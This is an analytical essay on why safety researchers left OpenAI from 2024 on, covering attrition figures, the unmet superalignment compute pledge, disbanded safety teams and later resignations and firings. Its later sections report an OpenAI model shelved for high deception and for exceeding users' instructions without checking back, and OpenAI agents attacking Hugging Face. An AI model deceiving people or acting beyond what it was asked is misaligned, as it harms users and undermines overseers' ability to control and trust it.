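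Several of the complaints from 2024 would still be hard to bring under SB 53. Krueger's worries about inequality and the environment fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Saunders could not easily have reported that engineers could have stolen GPT-4, because he would have needed to connect such a theft to mass casualties or enormous damage. He would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had publicly misrepresented its security when describing how it managed catastrophic risk. An employee could report a skipped review like the one in India if the developer's published framework required that review. Kokotajlo took his concerns about that incident to a newspaper, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who did the same.

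## Whether the exits form a pattern

People who called the departures a pattern could have meant that safety staff were leaving OpenAI unusually fast, that they were leaving for the same reason, or that their reason was a fair criticism of the company. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers may leave in large numbers because a rival has offered to double their pay, and a whole team may be mistaken in thinking its employer is reckless.

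### How fast safety staff left

Five of the seven people on each list from May 2024 had worked on the superalignment team: Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Leike said in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people. At that size, it lost about 25% of its members in the six months after the board crisis, or about 17% if it had grown to 30 as he expected. Izmailov was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him, and without him the loss is between 13% and 20%.

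Kokotajlo gave a much higher figure in August 2024, telling Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, a loss of 47%. Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

Goldman's article does not list the 30 people Kokotajlo had in mind. The eight plus Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself make 14, so his figure is at least plausible. The match may be a coincidence, since including Lowe, O'Keefe and Krueger would bring the total to 17. Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months and was estimating. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but gave no count.

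Whether these losses were unusual depends on how fast people leave OpenAI in general. The best figure comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It found that 67% of the employees OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta.

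OpenAI therefore lost a third of these recruits in two years. If they left at a steady rate, the share remaining after *m* months would be 0.67 to the power of *m*/24, so about 9.5% would leave in six months and 12.5% in eight. The table applies those rates to different definitions of safety staff.

| Group | Size | Known exits | Share lost | Exits expected at OpenAI's general rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
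| Superalignment team at its July 2023 size | 20 | 5 in six months | 25% | 2 |
| Superalignment team, if it grew as planned | 30 | 5 in six months | 17% | 3 |
| Everyone working on alignment, including human feedback | 100 | At least 6 in six months | At least 6% | 9 or 10 |
| AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's count | 30 | 14 in about eight months | 47% | 4 |

By Kokotajlo's count, AGI safety staff left nearly four times as fast as OpenAI's recruits usually did. Fourteen exits in eight months would be normal only for a group of about 112 people. That is close to Leike's estimate of how many people at OpenAI worked on alignment, including those using human feedback to improve current models. If all of them count as safety staff, the known departures could be normal. But nobody was listing departures from the human feedback teams, so the true loss from the larger group may have been well above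 6%.

The superalignment team's losses are less striking than they first look. The team lost five people when two or three would have been normal, and four of the five left in pairs. People also started counting because several exits had come close together, and a rate measured over the worst few months will always look high. Kokotajlo's figure is stronger evidence because the exits it counts continued through the summer.

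SignalFire's figure is only a rough comparison. It covers people in every kind of job during their first two years, whereas Sutskever had been at OpenAI since 2015. It also includes part of the period when the safety staff were leaving. A better comparison would use safety teams of similar size at other AI companies, but no such figures have been published.

Kokotajlo's estimate also became broader in retelling. In October, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. He did not mention that this was one former employee's estimate or that it covered only about 30 people who worked on AGI. The evidence supports an unusually high departure rate for that small group, but not for everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI.

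### Whether they left for the same reason

Kokotajlo did not think anyone had organised the exits. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman, and he linked this to the company's growing focus on products. The exits were spread from February to August, which fits his explanation. But Goldman's article does not include reasons from the eight people who left over the summer, and Kokotajlo only suspected that they agreed with him.

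The case that the spring departures had a common reason depends mainly on Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders, who all said they had lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders handled safety. Krueger shared some of their concerns. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, O'Keefe wanted an independent role, and Izmailov did not choose to leave.

The board crisis could explain some of the exits even if there was no disagreement about safety. Sutskever had helped remove Altman, who then came back as his boss, and a chief scientist in that position would probably have left almost any company. The crisis may also have made the leadership less patient with Aschenbrenner, if his account of the lawyer's questions is right.

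For Kokotajlo and Saunders, however, the crisis is hard to separate from their worries about safety. They had relied on the board to restrain the company, and they learned from the crisis that it could not. More safety staff left in the summer and autumn of 2024, as the crisis receded, which suggests that anger over it was not the only cause of the exits. By then, though, staff had other reasons to leave, including Leike's criticisms and the exit agreements.

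Better offers elsewhere could also have drawn people away. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was the fashionable new startup.

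Google DeepMind is an example of an AI company losing many famous researchers at once for reasons other than safety. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years at Google. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le also left that month. Three current and two former employees, none of whom mentioned safety, told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's recent losses came from rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

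Money is a poor explanation for the best-documented exits from OpenAI. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his net worth, and Saunders said he did not want to join another AI company. A move to Anthropic is harder to interpret, because a safety researcher could go there for the shares, for the safety work or for both. Meyer wrote that Schulman had left to concentrate on making AI safe, but Anthropic was also an attractive employer for someone who did not care about safety.

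Miles Brundage's resignation in October 2024 shows that one person can leave for several reasons. He wanted to publish more freely, and he thought people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from someone in the industry. Meyer suggested that his reduced role was another reason. Brundage's job had once covered safety testing and current policy questions, but OpenAI had narrowed it to preparing for AGI and hired experienced political figures, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, to run other policy work. When Brundage left, his economic research team was moving to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Meyer thought this change, known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered", might have been what finally made him leave. That is only a guess, since Brundage did not mention it in his post.

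Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, which sounds much like Kokotajlo's farewell email. But he did not break with the company as Kokotajlo did. He thought OpenAI's leaders would largely agree with him, thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his post, and encouraged others to work there. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new research, but he hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence.

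Two more of the 2024 departures came closer to a protest. Rosie Campbell, whose team was dissolving, cited changes in OpenAI's culture and in her ability to do safety work, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Steven Adler had led safety research for product launches and for more speculative future systems. He left late in 2024 after four years and announced it in January 2025. In a post quoted in Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside".

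Adler criticized the whole industry. He argued that even a company that wanted to build AGI responsibly would face rivals willing to cut corners, and that this pushed everyone to go faster. On the day Adler announced his departure, Altman responded to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. If Adler was right about the race, replacing OpenAI's leaders would have solved only part of the problem.

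Later exits from other companies support his view. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Tech Brew (2026) had already covered a run of departures from AI companies that February. It described turnover at big technology firms as normal but said so many prominent exits in a short time pointed to "a bigger ethical problem". The run included Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who left xAI with friendly farewells. Their exits fit that explanation poorly, as O'Keefe's had in 2024.

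Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August 2024, also criticised OpenAI harshly, but his reasons differed from the safety staff's. He said the company had broken copyright law in training its models and that chatbots did society more harm than good. His complaint concerned products already on sale rather than preparations for AGI.

The agreement among safety staff should also count for somewhat less because many of them chose their jobs out of a fear that companies would handle advanced AI badly. People who share that fear are likely to react similarly when something goes wrong, so Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders reached their conclusions less independently than three employees chosen at random would have. However, they knew more than most of their colleagues about the company's safety work.

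About half of Kokotajlo's 30 people stayed, and he told Goldman that some former superalignment staff could pursue similar projects on other teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who joined as a safety analyst in 2021, took over the safety systems team in 2024 and ran it for two years. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to help found the startup Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She would be unlikely to return for that work if she thought the company was hopelessly reckless.

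Staying is weak evidence of approval. An employee may disagree with the leadership but stay because they think they can do more good from inside. David Robinson stayed for more than two years after Leike left, then resigned with a similar complaint about OpenAI's culture.

The evidence supports the view that a core group of safety-minded staff left because they had stopped trusting OpenAI to put safety ahead of products. It does not support the same conclusion about everyone on the lists of departures, and we can only guess why most of those who left in the summer of 2024 did so.

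### The missing computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power is one of the easiest to test, because the company had published a number. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation reported that the superalignment team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. The passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, attributes the figure to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher added that most of this compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

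The pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the total grew. But the total would have had to grow tenfold in ten months for that share to fall to 2%.

OpenAI had promised the compute over four years without a timetable, so it could also have planned to spend most of it later. But a planned delay would not explain the problem if The New Yorker's account is accurate. The magazine reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

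The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this, but its denial, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not give another figure for the team's share. The four sources are anonymous and had an interest in the team's success, but their account agrees with Leike's public statements in 2024 and with earlier reporting. This complaint is the best supported of those the former staff made.

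Leike also told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". People who had stayed because of it had less reason to remain once they realised the company would not provide the promised compute.

### What happened to the safety teams

The superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team in October 2024. A month earlier, Altman had announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

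In July 2026 Heidecke left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

Each reorganisation may have an innocent explanation. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may catch problems earlier than a separate team would, and the mission alignment staff kept jobs at the company. But a separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget and object when nobody else wants to. Its members may lose that support when they report to managers with other priorities. By early 2026 OpenAI had closed three teams whose main purpose was to prepare for AGI or keep the company to its mission, which supports Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI was marginalising this work.

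Altman's remarks also support it. In an interview for The New Yorker's investigation, he said his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run safety projects or "at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The reply is weak evidence of what researchers were doing, but it would have been odd in July 2023, when OpenAI was publicly warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

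Saunders's claim that release dates took priority over careful testing also has some support. Meyer reports that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch. Whether that was too short depends on which tests they needed to run, but the schedule fits Toner's account of colleagues who doubted that the company could meet its commitments in time.

### Robinson's resignation

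Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, gave the 2024 critics their most direct support. He resigned after three and a half years, explaining why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

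Robinson criticized OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He asked readers to imagine a group of autonomous AI agents shutting down hospitals. A company can correct a rude chatbot after its release, but it may not be able to undo that kind of damage.

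He pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Saunders had praised the Apollo programme for similar reasons two years earlier. Robinson did not think new rules would be enough unless the culture changed too.

His job makes him a valuable witness, because writing a safety report requires learning which tests the company ran and what the results were. But he was describing OpenAI in 2026, so his essay supports the earlier critics' prediction about where the company was heading more than their specific claims about 2024. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

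Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently posted about AI safety. They accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

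The dispute closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both cases OpenAI said safety researchers had shared information improperly, and the researchers said they had angered the company by raising concerns. A second case makes it more likely that OpenAI and its safety staff disagree about what staff may share with outsiders. It does not show who was right in either case, because a company with valuable secrets sometimes has good reason to fire someone for revealing them.

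### Decisions in OpenAI's favour

OpenAI formed a safety and security committee in May 2024, which is modest evidence that the company took the criticism seriously. Altman was originally a member, but by September 2024 he had left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, had become chair. This gave directors other than the chief executive a formal part in safety decisions, as Saunders had wanted. The committee's value depends on whether it can stop a release that executives want, which its existence alone doesn't show.

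A much better example came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model would also go beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

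The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, with three in September alone. It had also merged its safety teams into research only two months before, but safety tests could evidently still stop a launch. The News International reports that OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

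OpenAI tested a much more powerful system, found a serious problem and gave up a planned release. This is strong evidence against the view that the company would always put a product ahead of safety, and particularly against Kokotajlo's prediction about how it would behave once it had such systems.

It is less clear that the company would make the same choice if safety conflicted more with profit. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. The choice did the company limited harm, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but safety staff considered dangerous for reasons customers could not see.

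The shelving also does not resolve Saunders's objection about who decides. OpenAI judged its own model and could have judged differently. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone about releasing a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. He wanted outside review. OpenAI made a good decision in September, but that does not remove the need for such review. Its missing compute in 2024 also does not prove that every later decision was careless.

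A decision in 2026 also cannot refute a complaint about 2024, since OpenAI may have improved because of the departures, the criticism that followed them or its own incidents. The critics' evidence is strongest on the computing pledge and the fate of teams preparing for AGI. It is weaker on their broader claim that OpenAI would fail to act responsibly once the danger was plain, because in at least one important case the company did act.

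### Critics who thought the danger exaggerated

The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the safety staff were worrying about the wrong problem. They doubted that AGI was close, and argued in 2024 that AI could help with what they considered the true existential risks, such as climate change and future pandemics. They also objected that much of the concern about AGI came from researchers and organisations whose funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that strongly emphasises preventing human extinction.

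Their argument could partly explain why many of the people who left agreed, since people from the same movement may have arrived with the same assumptions. It has no bearing on how many left. A shared fear may drive staff out as quickly when it is mistaken as when it is justified.

The critics' view matters most in judging whether OpenAI deserved the blame. If the critics were right about AGI, the company could safely have waited to expand its long-term safety research. It would still have broken a public promise about compute, and Microsoft would still have skipped a safety review in India, but those failures would have been less dangerous than Kokotajlo and Saunders feared.

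Ng, Li and LeCun made this case before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the company shelved a model that had tried to deceive its researchers. These events show that AI systems can deceive people and act without permission well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, though they don't show that AI will threaten human survival. Deception and unauthorized action were among the problems the superalignment team had been hired to study.
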